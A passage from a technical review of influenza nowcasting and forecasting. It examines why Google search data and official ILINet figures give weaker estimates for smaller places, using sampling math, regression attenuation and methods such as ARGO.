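Olson and colleagues provide the best comparison that includes the nation. They checked Google Flu Trends estimates from 2003 to 2013 against CDC's clinic data for the United States and the Mid-Atlantic states. For New York City, they used the city health department's daily data on emergency department visits for flu-like illness. The table gives the squared correlation between the estimates and these figures, both in the period Google used to build each model and in the period after it.

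| | Nation | Mid-Atlantic | New York City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 model, period used to build it | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 2008 model, later weeks | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2009 model, period used to build it | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2009 model, later weeks | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Much of the large drop in accuracy from nation to city in the second row probably comes from the spring 2009 outbreak, which the model missed everywhere. Its estimates peaked at about 1.5% in all three places, while flu-like illness reached 2.7% of visits nationally, 4.9% in the Mid-Atlantic and 14.3% in New York City's emergency departments. The score was worst where the outbreak was largest. For the city, Olson and colleagues also had to use the 2008 model's estimates for New York State.

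The 2009 model's accuracy did not fall steadily as the area got smaller. In the later weeks, its squared correlation was higher for the city than for the nation. In 2012–13, it overestimated the size of the epidemic by a factor of 2.7 for the nation, 2.1 for the Mid-Atlantic and 3.0 for the city. In the mild 2011–12 season, its squared correlation was lowest for the Mid-Atlantic, at 0.37, compared with 0.88 for the nation and 0.80 for the city.

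The loss is clearer in the 2009 model's reconstruction of the spring 2009 wave, which Google's engineers had used to build the model. Its estimates came to 94% of the wave's official size for the nation, 71% for the Mid-Atlantic and 28% for New York City. So a model can reproduce an epidemic well on average across the country while badly underestimating it where it was most severe. The city figure is the least reliable because it is based on emergency visits, and the share of those that are for flu-like illness may differ from the share in ordinary clinics.

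In the autumn wave, the city's estimates also rose and peaked three weeks before the emergency department figures. The squared correlation between the two series was 0.51 week by week, but 0.89 after a three-week shift. This kind of error can disappear in national data, which average early and late local epidemics together. New York City has more people than most states, so its results are weak evidence of how well the service worked in Vermont or Wyoming.

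### Visits to CDC's website

Visits to CDC's website, a related signal, were also a weaker guide to flu in the states. Caldwell, Fairchild and Del Valle (2019), in *Nowcasting Influenza Incidence with CDC Web Traffic Data*, counted weekly views of ten flu-related pages from January 2013 to May 2016. They used linear regression to match the counts to official figures for flu-like illness in the nation, nine groups of states called census divisions, and eight individual states. They tried different pages and seasons, and compared page views with illness in the same week or the next.

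The best squared correlation for the nation was 0.91. The best result for each division ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, with a median of 0.89. Among the eight states, the best results ranged from 0.66 in Maine to about 0.92 in Texas, with a median of 0.80. Caldwell and colleagues concluded that page views could inform national and division models, but not a model for each state.

The gap was wider in some seasons. With the pages on symptoms, treatment and current flu activity, the best state result without a time shift was 0.61 in 2013–14 and 0.58 in 2014–15. The best national results in those seasons were 0.80 and 0.78, but they used different selections of pages.

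These figures all overstate accuracy, because the researchers fitted and scored each model on the same weeks and then selected the best results. Even the national relation was unstable from year to year. When they used all ten pages and combined the 2012–13 and 2013–14 seasons, the national squared correlation was only 0.06.

The comparison between levels is also weakened by differences in the official figures. CDC supplied those for the nation and the divisions, but eight health departments with different reporting systems supplied those for the states. Texas had the best fit, which the researchers think was partly because it was the only state to supply figures for the summer. The poorer fit in the other states could therefore be partly due to the official figures rather than the page views.

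## Why is the search signal weaker in smaller places?

Fewer people search in a small place, so chance has a larger effect on how many of them look up flu in a given week. Google's engineers could count every search when they built the original Google Flu Trends, but outside researchers mostly rely on Google Trends, which adds more noise and reports many low counts as zero. Both problems are worse for states than for the nation as a whole.

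### How Google produces the index

The Google Trends index is a query's share of sampled searches in one place, scaled so that the highest value is 100. Google uses a random sample because going through its full records would take too long, and it ignores repeated searches by the same person within a short time. To protect privacy, it replaces counts below a threshold with zeros.

Google also rounds the scaled values to whole numbers. Rounding barely affects high values, but a reported 1 can stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5. If one week of intense news coverage sets the maximum, most ordinary weeks may be reported as 1 or 2.

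Some of the noise is deliberate. According to its current help page, Google adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these are most noticeable for queries with little search interest. An earlier version of the page does not mention them.

The sample also changes daily. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) reports that Google stores its results for a day and draws a new sample at midnight UTC. A researcher who repeats Monday's request on Tuesday will therefore get slightly different numbers, even for weeks that ended years ago.

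### How much noise sampling adds

Djorno and colleagues describe the sampling with the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when items are drawn at random and not put back. Suppose people in a state make $N$ searches in a week, $K$ of them for the query, and Google samples $n$ of the $N$. The probability that the sample contains exactly $k$ searches for the query is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

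With $p = K/N$ for the query's true share, the average count is $np$ and the variance is

$$\text{Var}(k) = np(1-p)\,\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

Flu queries are rare, so $1-p$ is almost 1. If the sample is also a small part of all searches, the last fraction is close to 1 too, and the variance is about $np$. The standard deviation is then about $1/\sqrt{np}$ times the average count, and the chance that the sample contains no searches for the query is about $e^{-np}$.

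The table applies this to an invented query that makes up 1 in 100,000 searches everywhere.

| Searches in the sample | Expected count | Relative noise | Chance of a count of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 100 | 10% | almost none |
| 1 million | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |

If interest in the query rose by 30% in a week, the expected count in the largest sample would rise from 100 to 130. That increase is about twice the typical random difference between two weeks, so a model would have a fair chance of detecting it. In the middle sample, the count would rise from 10 to 13, a change that random variation could easily produce.

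In the smallest sample, the scaling makes the problem worse. Suppose interest in the query stayed constant for a year, with an expected count of 1 each week. The highest weekly count would most likely be 4. Google would scale that week to 100 and every other week to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, so the chart would show large swings even though interest never changed.

The privacy threshold adds more zeros. If Google reported every count below 5 as zero, a threshold invented for this example, the query with an expected count of 10 would show a zero in about 3% of weeks, and the query with an expected count of 1 would show a zero in more than 99% of weeks.

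### Do smaller places get smaller samples?

Google doesn't publish its sample sizes or thresholds, so the example assumes that a small state gets a small sample. This is plausible because the Google service for researchers that Kandula and colleagues used samples 10–15% of all searches, which would give Wyoming far fewer sampled searches than California. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) describes the public tool as drawing one random sample a day from the whole database, which would have the same effect.

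If Google instead sampled the same number of searches in every state, a query with the same share of searches would have the same expected count everywhere, and sampling would add no more noise in Wyoming than in California. It could add less if the sample included most of Wyoming's searches, because the fraction $(N-n)/(N-1)$ would then be well below 1. Wyoming could still have more zeros if the threshold applies to the actual number of people who searched, because the same share of a smaller population is fewer people.

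Moon and Barlev have the most direct evidence on this. They downloaded the same data on six different days, for the United States and for each state. They compared a rare search, "I'm sad", with the broader topic of sadness, and weekly data with daily data. They used the intraclass correlation to measure how well the downloads agreed. It is 1 when all the downloads are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

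Agreement between downloads was lower in states with fewer people, for the rarer search, and for daily data. It also fell as the share of zeros in a series rose. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for series without zeros, 0.73 for those with up to 10% zeros, and 0.06 for those with more than 50%, so two downloads of a series in the last group are almost unrelated. One reason is that a week that is zero in one download can have a high value in the next.

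We would expect these results if smaller states got smaller samples, but they don't prove it, because a threshold on the number of searchers would also reduce agreement in small states. Both explanations have much the same consequences for a forecaster.

Access to complete counts would help but would not solve the problem. If ten people in a small state search for a flu medicine in an average week, the number will vary by about three from week to week because of chance differences in who falls ill and searches. The original Google Flu Trends had this kind of noise too, although it did not depend on public samples. Outsiders are also unlikely to get complete counts. Google launched an official interface for downloading Trends data in July 2025, but only a very limited number of testers could use it (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026, *GoogleTrendArchive*).

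### How common are zeros?

Yang and colleagues measured the share of zeros in the weekly data for the 161 flu-related queries and topics in their state model. The table shows this share for the nation and selected states.

| Place | Zeros |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 1.4% |
| California | 13.5% |
| Texas | 16.8% |
| Illinois | 26.4% |
| Louisiana | 48.7% |
| Vermont | 77.4% |
| Wyoming | 79.8% |

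Louisiana is the median of the 50 states and Washington DC. In 23 states and in Washington DC, more than half of all values were zeros. Places with fewer people had a larger share of zeros, with a few exceptions. Washington DC had fewer zeros than Delaware (63% against 73%) although it has fewer residents, perhaps because commuters search from their offices.

Ning and colleagues report that most queries had far more zeros in the HHS regional data than in the national data. Google Trends does not let users select these regions, so Yang and colleagues built regional series by averaging the states, weighted by population. A zero from Wyoming is then treated as if nobody there had searched, which lowers the regional average slightly.

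Zeros are the biggest problem at the start of an epidemic. While flu is rare, few people search for it, and many queries stay below the threshold. The index for a small state may then stay at zero for weeks and jump once enough people are ill, so it shows little of the gradual rise that a health department most wants to see.

The states with the most zeros also tend to gain least from search-based models. Over 2014–2020, Yang and colleagues' model, ARGOX, had a lower MSE than the persistence baseline everywhere, but it was only 3% to 11% lower in Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii and Washington DC, where 63% to 78% of values were zeros. It was 38% lower in California and 50% lower in Georgia, where 30% of values were zeros. The pattern is not consistent, since ARGOX reduced the MSE by 35% in Arkansas but by only 18% in Arizona, which had fewer zeros. The zeros are probably only part of the reason,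 because small states also differ in other ways that could limit the gain, including noisier official figures.

### The rise in zeros in 2024

The search data became much sparser in early 2024. Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded data for the same 161 keywords in 52 locations. On February 11, 64% of the values were zeros. Two weeks later the share was 84%, and by April 21 it was 87%, leaving 13% of the values usable. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros doubled.

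The keywords and places were the same, and a change in how people searched during those few weeks could hardly have altered data that go back years. Djorno and colleagues suspect another update to Google's algorithm, though they could not say what had changed. They found that the number of zeros stayed high afterwards. In the invented example, a fairly modest change would be enough to produce many more zeros. With an expected count of 10 and a threshold of 5, about 3% of weeks are zeros. Raising the threshold to 10 would increase this to 46%, and halving the sample instead would increase it to 44%.

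The problem may have begun before 2024. In the earlier data from Yang and colleagues, the share of zeros averaged about 49% across places, for a list of the same length and probably the same queries. The comparison with 64% is rough because the two studies may have covered different periods.

A researcher who downloads the search data today gets a sparser history than researchers got a few years ago, even for the same weeks. Most published tests of state nowcasts used the earlier data, so their results may be better than the same methods could achieve now, at least without extra work on the data.

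Djorno and colleagues later expanded the list to about 500 terms per place, which gave them 28,580 series. Zeros made up 30% or less of the values in only 814 of these, and between 30% and 99% in another 8,841. The researchers discarded the rest as almost empty or as duplicates.

### What noise does to a regression

Most nowcasting models learn from past data how much %ILI rises when searches rise. Noise in the search data makes this relation look weaker than it is. Suppose the true relation is

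$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is %ILI and $x_t$ is the true share of searches for a query. The researcher sees only $w_t = x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is random noise unrelated to either $x_t$ or $\varepsilon_t$. A regression estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of $w$ and $y$ by the variance of $w$. The noise doesn't change the covariance, but it increases the variance. With plenty of data, the estimated slope is therefore

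$$\hat{\beta} \approx \beta \, \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true share and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the noise. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and the fraction is the reliability of the predictor. If half of the variation in the search data is noise, the model will find only half of the true slope.

Attenuation is more severe in a model that also uses last week's %ILI. Last week's figure already accounts for most of the movement in flu searches, because both follow the same epidemic. Searches can add only what last week's figure does not explain, and the noise has to be compared with this much smaller part:

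$$\hat{\beta} \approx \beta \, \frac{\sigma_{x|z}^2}{\sigma_{x|z}^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{x|z}^2$ is the variance in the true share that remains after accounting for last week's %ILI, written as $z$.

To see how much difference this makes, assume that the invented query's true share has a standard deviation of half its average over the training period, and that last week's %ILI explains 80% of the variance in that share. The table gives the slope each model would estimate as a fraction of the true slope, ignoring thresholds and rounding.

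| Expected count | Searches alone | Searches with last week's %ILI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 96% | 83% |
| 10 | 71% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

A model with an expected count of 1 would give the query almost no weight and rely on past %ILI instead. The smaller slope limits the error from noise, but it also keeps the nowcast close to what a model without searches would have produced, so the nowcast will react late when flu rises quickly. This may help explain why Kandula and colleagues found a state's own searches no more useful than its region's. Regional searches are less specific to the state but also less noisy, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

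The intraclass correlations that Moon and Barlev measured can serve as estimates of reliability. In a model that uses only searches, the estimated slope would be about 95% of the true slope if the search series has no zeros, 73% if it has a few, and 6% if it is mostly zeros. These numbers come from searches about sadness, but flu searches vary much more over the year, so they are probably more reliable for the same amount of noise.

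A different problem arises when the training data and the data used for the estimate have different amounts of noise. A slope learned from national data, which has little noise, is too steep for a small state, so the model will turn random changes in the state's searches into changes in estimated flu. The same would happen to a model trained on downloads from before February 2024 and then used with newer data.

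### Choosing queries from a single download

Results can also depend on which day's sample a researcher uses. Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Samples Shape Significance*, tested this with 24 papers from leading economics journals. They downloaded each paper's Google Trends data again on 40 days and repeated the original analysis each time. On average, the t-statistics, which compare an effect with its uncertainty, were 31% smaller than in the published papers. Only 55% of the repeated results were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 85% of the originals, and 9% had the opposite sign. Replication was weakest for the papers whose data varied most between downloads.

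Attenuation can't explain most of this, because most of the papers used Google Trends to measure an outcome. Random noise in an outcome makes a slope less certain but doesn't systematically shrink it. Ale and colleagues point instead to selection. When a lucky sample produces a strong result, researchers are more likely to report it and journals to publish it.

If researchers compare hundreds of queries with a state's %ILI using a single download of search data and keep the best matches, some will have matched because of chance in that day's sample. The risk is greatest in small states, where chance accounts for more of the variation in each series. Testing the chosen queries on a new download would reveal some of these false matches.

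### Why averaging downloads is not enough

Google draws a new sample each day, so researchers can reduce the sampling noise by averaging downloads from several days. If the samples are independent, averaging six of them would cut a relative noise of 32% to about 13%. Averaging would not remove the random variation in who fell ill and searched.

The main difficulty for a nowcast is the waiting time. The flu week ends on Saturday, so a researcher who starts on Sunday will have the sixth download on Friday, when CDC normally publishes the official figure. Averaging can therefore improve the data for past weeks but not for the current one. It can also create the mismatch described above, because a model trained on averaged data will have a slope that is too steep for a single noisy download. Researchers can instead combine related queries or smooth each series over time without waiting.

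Other errors are the same in every download, so averaging cannot remove them. Google changed how it assigns searches to places or collects its data in 2011, 2016 and 2022. Djorno and colleagues cite evidence that the January 2022 change raised the reported volumes, so later values are not directly comparable with earlier ones. ARGOX trains on the latest two years of data, so for two years after such a change, its training data would include values from both before and after it.

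Changes in how Google assigns searches to places affect only the smaller areas. If Google moves a search from Kansas to Missouri, the national total stays the same. These changes can especially distort the data for a small state next to a large one. New York has about 20 million people and Vermont about 650,000. If people in both states search equally often and Google wrongly assigns 2% of New York's searches to Vermont, correcting the mistake would cut Vermont's total by 38% and raise New York's by about 2%.

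Searches may also be a poorer guide to %ILI in states where fewer people are online, as Yang and colleagues warn, and Djorno and colleagues think that better processing can't fully solve this. Low internet use means smaller search counts and therefore more noise, although it doesn't directly reduce the index, because Google divides by all searches in the state. It also leaves some groups out. If older people in a state seldom use Google, an outbreak that mainly affects them may barely appear in the state's searches. A model fitted to the state's own %ILI can adjust for this difference if it is constant, but not if it changes with the age of the people who are ill.

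### National news and local flu

News coverage can distort a national flu estimate, but it is a greater problem for state estimates because the news often reaches the whole country, including states with little flu. Suppose two states have equal populations. In the first, flu is widespread and prompts 100 searches per million people. In the second, it has hardly begun and prompts 10. A national news story then adds 20 searches per million in each state. Searches rise by 20% in the first state, 200% in the second, and 36% in the two combined. A model that treats all searches as signs of illness would make its largest relative error in the state with the least flu.

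Some of the queries in use seem particularly sensitive to news coverage. The list from Yang and colleagues includes "flu texas", which people in Ohio might type after a report of an outbreak in Texas. It also includes the topics "Spanish flu" and "avian influenza", which people are more likely to look up out of curiosity or worry than because they have a fever. Yang and colleagues mention sensitivity to media coverage as a limitation and suggest adding data on the amount of coverage to future models.

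There is little direct evidence on how large the effect is in individual states. The early peak in search estimates for New York City in autumn 2009 may be one example. National coverage of the pandemic could have prompted people in the city to search before the local wave arrived, although Olson and colleagues' data can't show whether it did.

A national news story raises searches in every state at once, so data from other states will not cancel out the resulting error. Comparing the estimates with the state's own recent %ILI is more useful, but the correction can begin only after the first misleading week, when the official figure is published.

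## Why is flu itself harder to measure and predict in smaller places?

Flu forecasts are less accurate for smaller places even when they use no search data. In *Multiscale influenza forecasting*, Osthus and Moran (2021) tested Dante, a statistical model fitted only to past ILINet figures. The mean squared error of its forecasts was 1.92 for the nation, 2.44 for the HHS regions and 3.16 for the states. Another model that used no search data had larger errors, which also rose from nation to region to state. Dante came first in both FluSight competitions in 2018–19, one national and regional and the other for states, although some of its competitors used Google searches.

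### Sampling noise in the official figure

%ILI describes the patients who happened to visit the participating clinics that week, so it varies by chance, like an opinion poll. If the true proportion is $p$ and the clinics report $n$ independent visits, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true %ILI is 3%, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points for 1,000 visits, 0.17 points for 10,000, and about 0.01 points for the 2.4 million visits that providers nationwide reported in the last full week of December 2025. A state with 1,000 visits could easily report 2.5% one week and 3.5% the next without any change in the amount of illness.

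Most states have far more than 1,000 visits. An even split of the national total would give each about 47,000, and a standard error of 0.08 points. But the formula assumes that visits are independent, and visits to the same clinic are not. An outbreak at one school can fill a nearby clinic with feverish children while the rest of the state is quiet. If each clinic reports $k$ visits, and $\rho$ is the correlation between visits to the same clinic, the standard error becomes

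$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the standard error for 10,000 visits spread over 100 clinics rises from 0.17 to 0.24 points. If the same visits come from 10 large clinics, it rises to 0.57 points, about what 900 independent visits would give. A state with few clinics can therefore have a noisy %ILI even if each clinic sees many patients.

The official data fit this account. Osthus and Moran found that the week-to-week volatility of %ILI was highest in the states and lowest for the nation, and that it fell as the number of patients rose. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, estimated the noise in each place separately. The method smooths each past season's curve, allows for the usual jumps at holidays, and treats what is left as noise with variance

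$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{1+\alpha}$$

where $\theta$ is the underlying proportion of ILI visits. This is the polling formula with $1+\alpha$ in place of the number of visits. North Dakota, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands had the most noise by this measure, and California, Illinois and New York City had the least. Osthus advises using the estimates to compare places and not as exact measurements.

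The variance also depends on the usual level of illness, since it increases with $p$. Average %ILI is about two and a half times the national average in Washington DC and about a fifth of it in Montana. If the national average is 2%, Washington DC's noise variance would be about twelve times Montana's for the same number of independent visits.

### Changes in who reports

Suppose a state has ten clinics with equal numbers of visits. Nine have a %ILI of 2%, and the tenth, a children's clinic, has 12%, so the state's figure is 3%. If the children's clinic sends no report one week, the figure falls to 2%. In a state with 100 clinics in the same proportions, one missing report from a children's clinic would lower the figure by only 0.09 percentage points. A missing report doesn't change what people search for, so a nowcast based on searches would miss the drop in either state. Ning and colleagues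 warn that the choice of providers can already bias regional figures, and a state has fewer providers than its region.

Late reports also tend to cause larger errors in smaller areas. In Kandula and Shaman's comparison of first-published with final figures, the average MSE over the ten regions was about 0.15, five times the national value. Size is not the only influence, since Region 5, around the Great Lakes, had a slightly smaller error than the nation, while Region 9 had by far the largest.

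The states have no first-published figures from those years to compare. But a region's %ILI is a weighted average of the figures for the places in it, so when the region's figure is revised, at least one place's figure must change by at least as much. Region 2's figure for one week in January 2015 eventually fell by 1.2 points, so the figure for at least one place in the region must have fallen by 1.2 points or more.

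*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven seasons and found that forecasts for some regions were much less accurate when reporting was delayed.

State models also have less history to learn from. Public national figures go back to 1997–98, whereas the state figures that Osthus used begin in 2010, and CDC released them only years later. ARGOX trains on two years of data at a time, which covers only two winters. If the variance of the noise in %ILI doubles, a model needs about twice as many weeks to estimate the effect of searches equally well, so small states need a longer record than the nation does.

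### The lowest error a nowcast can reach

Researchers score a nowcast against the official figure, including its noise. Write the official figure as $y_t = \mu_t + e_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the true %ILI and $e_t$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$ that is independent from week to week. An estimate that equals $\mu_t$ every week still has an MSE of $\tau^2$. The persistence baseline contains the noise of two different weeks, so its MSE is

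$$D + 2\tau^2$$

where $D$ is the average squared weekly change in the true %ILI. The table takes $D$ as 0.3 and uses the noise from the polling formula at a %ILI of 3%.

| Visits per week | MSE of a perfect estimate | MSE of persistence | Relative MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The estimate is perfect in both rows, but with fewer visits its MSE is ten times as large and its relative MSE four times as large. Some of the apparent loss of skill in small states may also come from having fewer visits.

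The same reasoning limits how much of the error can come from noise. In Yang and colleagues' results for 2014–2020, persistence had an average state MSE of 0.473. Even if the true %ILI had never changed, the noise variance could not have been more than half of that, or about 0.24. ARGOX's MSE was 0.340, so at least 0.10 of it came from something other than noise and was in principle avoidable. This assumes that the noise is independent from week to week. If the same clinics push the figure up for several weeks in a row, last week's figure already includes part of this week's noise, and the limit no longer holds.

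### What averaging does

National and regional figures also benefit from averaging. Suppose a region consists of $m$ areas of equal population, the error in each has variance $s^2$, and the errors in any two areas have correlation $r$. The variance of the region's error is then

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

With ten areas and a correlation of 0.3, this is $0.37\,s^2$, so the region's error variance is 63% lower than that of a single area, even though the method is the same. With independent errors it would be $0.1\,s^2$. The variance can't fall below $r s^2$ however many areas there are, because averaging does not remove errors that all the areas share. Holidays cause such errors. Osthus found that %ILI jumps in most states at once in Christmas week and, to a lesser extent, at Thanksgiving.

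States differ in size, which reduces the benefit. If $w_i$ is each state's share of the region's population, the sum of the squared shares, $\sum w_i^2$, replaces $1/m$ in the formula. California has about 77% of the people in Region 9, so the region's four states cancel errors only about as well as 1.6 equal states would. This may be one reason Region 9's first-published figures were so unreliable, since a late batch of reports from California would affect most of the region.

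Averaging also smooths the epidemic itself. The table shows two invented states of equal size with identical epidemics two weeks apart, and no noise.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

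Persistence has an MSE of 3.5 in each state but only 1.4 for the average, which rises and falls more gently. The average is easier to predict, but it doesn't show that State A's epidemic was nearly over when State B's peaked.

Dante averages its state forecasts to produce its regional and national ones, so its stated uncertainty shows the effect of averaging directly. Its 90% interval for the nation three weeks ahead was 1.4 percentage points wide, about the same as its interval for a region one week ahead. Its interval for a region three weeks ahead was about as wide as its interval for a state one week ahead. Moving from nation to region, or from region to state, therefore widened the interval about as much as forecasting two weeks further ahead. The true difference is probably smaller, because the national and regional intervals were too narrow and contained the outcome less often than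 they should have.

### Are epidemics more irregular in small states?

*Synchrony, Waves, and Spatial Hierarchies in the Spread of Influenza* (Viboud, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2006) uses weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza in the 48 contiguous states and Washington DC from 1972 to 2002. An epidemic took 5.2 weeks on average to spread across the country. The most populous states tended to have their epidemics together. Epidemics in less populous states were more erratic, relative both to each other and to the national curve. The median gap between a local peak and the national one was 3.8 weeks in seasons dominated by A/H3N2 viruses, which are usually the severe ones, and 6.3 weeks in other seasons.

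A gap of several weeks is a serious problem for a model based on the assumption that a state follows the national curve. One likely cause is that fewer infected people travel to a small state, so the start of its epidemic depends more on chance. Viboud and colleagues found that commuting between states was a better predictor of how closely their epidemics matched than distance or air travel. Once flu arrived, it seems to have spread no differently in small states, since their supplementary analysis found no relation between a state's population and the average number of people each case infected.

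Some of the irregularity may be noise in the death counts, however. Wyoming probably had only a few pneumonia and influenza deaths in a typical week, so the apparent peak can easily fall in the wrong week by chance. Because of this problem, Viboud and colleagues combined Wyoming with Montana, and North Dakota with South Dakota, when they tested their model of how flu spreads. They also concluded that noise could not explain the slower spread in mild seasons, but they compared types of season, not large states with small ones.

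Later studies with more detailed data disagree about the role of population. *Local Variations in Spatial Synchrony of Influenza Epidemics* found the same pattern within one state, where the most populous counties had the most synchronized epidemics. *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* used doctor visits instead of deaths, and found that a city's population only marginally affected its chance of an early epidemic and that flu spread mainly between neighbouring places. *Spatial aggregation choice in the era of digital and administrative surveillance data* found no apparent link between a county's population and the timing of its epidemic. The last two results concern timing, though, and small places could still be less predictable without being consistently early or late.

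### Population and forecast error

White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, asked whether some places are harder to forecast whatever the model. Their measure starts by splitting a series into waves of different frequencies. If $f(\omega)$ is the share of the variation at frequency $\omega$, forecastability is

$$\Omega = 1 + \frac{1}{\log 2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\log f(\omega)\,d\omega$$

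It is 0% for pure noise, which contains all frequencies equally, and 100% for a single regular wave. White and León calculated it for hospital admissions with flu and COVID-19 in each state and nationally during 2022–23 and 2023–24, and compared it with the accuracy of forecasts made at the time.

Forecastability rose with population for both flu and COVID-19 in both seasons. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, it ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the nation, and the combined forecast's average relative error fell from about 25% to 21% as forecastability rose across that range. Most models had larger relative errors in less populous places. The combined flu forecast also improved more on persistence where forecastability was higher, as expected if noise limits how accurate a good model can be.

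White and León think the most likely explanation is that larger populations have less noise relative to the signal, rather than that flu spreads differently in them. Simple arithmetic supports this: chance alone will move a state's weekly admissions by about 20% if it expects 25, but only about 2% if it expects 2,500.

Their results apply less clearly to %ILI, which is a weekly percentage, because most of their analysis used daily counts summed over a moving seven-day window. With ordinary weekly counts, the relation between population and forecastability was not statistically significant for flu in either season, nor was it significant for the percentage of emergency department visits due to flu. A single season of weekly data has few points, so these results don't rule out a real effect.

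Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* that FluSight's evaluations show no simple relation between forecast accuracy and population. In Reich and colleagues' comparison, Region 1 (New England) was the most predictable of the eleven areas and Region 6 (Texas and its neighbours) the least. The nation came only third, behind Region 8, a group of thinly populated western states. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that the combined forecast's error for hospital admissions ranged across the states from 0.58 to 1.08 times the baseline's in the first season, and from 0.63 to 1.00 times in the second.

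Neither evaluation was designed to test the effect of population, and Reich and colleagues' comparison is poorly suited to it. All ten regions have more than 10 million people, so sampling noise differs much less among them than between California and Wyoming. Forecasts also score higher the closer they are to the official figure, and getting close is easier where %ILI is low and steady. In Region 1, a forecast that only repeated the historical average scored 0.37, three times its score in Region 6.

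Forecasts for small places can look better or worse than those for large places depending on how error is measured. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* grouped counties by population because small counties often report few or no cases, which can make forecasts for them look accurate. When *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* divided errors by hospital capacity, the less populous counties had larger and more variable errors. Overall, the evidence supports a real disadvantage for small places, but differences in reporting and in the usual level of illness can easily hide it.

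### Which of these problems could better search data reduce?

Better search data could help most when flu's timing is irregular. If flu reaches a state three weeks before the rest of the country, neither the national curve nor last week's figure will show the rise in time, but searches from that state might. Cleaner search data would also let a model learn the relation between searches and %ILI from fewer weeks, which would partly make up for the short history of state figures.

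A model can't use searches to predict which patients happen to visit the participating clinics, or whether a clinic will fail to report. Searches also can't replace the averaging that a single state lacks, although a model can recover some of it by pooling data from several places. Osthus and Moran suggest recruiting more providers to ILINet, which would reduce the noise in the official figure. For a state with ten clinics, that might improve measured accuracy more than any change to the search data.

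## Which searches should be counted, and how can sparse ones be used?

A nowcaster can find hundreds of flu-related queries for a state, but most models learn from only about two years of weekly data, because search habits change and older data can be misleading. With 500 candidate queries and 104 weeks, some will match %ILI by chance. If all 500 series were random noise, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with %ILI. Real search series follow the seasons and change slowly, so 104 weeks of them contain much less independent information. If they contained only as much as 20 independent weeks, the best of 500 unrelated series would have a correlation of about 0.6.

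Sparse data make lucky matches more common. Suppose a query's index is zero in all but three weeks of the two years, and flu season takes up a third of each year. The chance that all three weeks fall in flu season is 1 in 27. Among 500 such queries, 18 or 19 would appear only during flu season by luck, and would look like good predictors.

Dropping every query with many zeros would remove this risk, but it would also remove most of the data in about half the states. Researchers have therefore worked on choosing queries that will still track flu next year and on getting usable numbers from queries that few people type.

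### ARGO and the L1 penalty

The most widely copied solution to the first problem is ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), from Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Google Flu Trends had added all its queries together and ignored recent official figures. ARGO gives each query its own weight and also uses the past year of %ILI:

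$$y_t = \mu + \alpha_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_{52}\, y_{t-52} + \beta_1 X_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_{100}\, X_{100,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logit of national %ILI in week $t$, and $X_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of the search volume for query $i$ in that week. The model adds 0.5 to each volume first, because zero has no logarithm. The 52 lagged terms cover both last week's level and the level at the same time last year.

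Including the constant $\mu$, ARGO has 153 coefficients to estimate from 104 weeks. Ordinary regression can't do this, since infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data perfectly. ARGO instead minimises the squared error plus a charge on the size of the coefficients, known as an L1 penalty or lasso:

$$\sum_{t}\Bigl(y_t - \mu - \sum_{j}\alpha_j y_{t-j} - \sum_{i}\beta_i X_{i,t}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_j|\alpha_j| + \sum_i|\beta_i|\Bigr)$$

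A larger $\lambda$ means smaller coefficients. The effect is easiest to see when the predictors are on the same scale and uncorrelated. If ordinary regression would give a coefficient $b$, the L1 penalty changes it to

$$\text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - c,\ 0)$$

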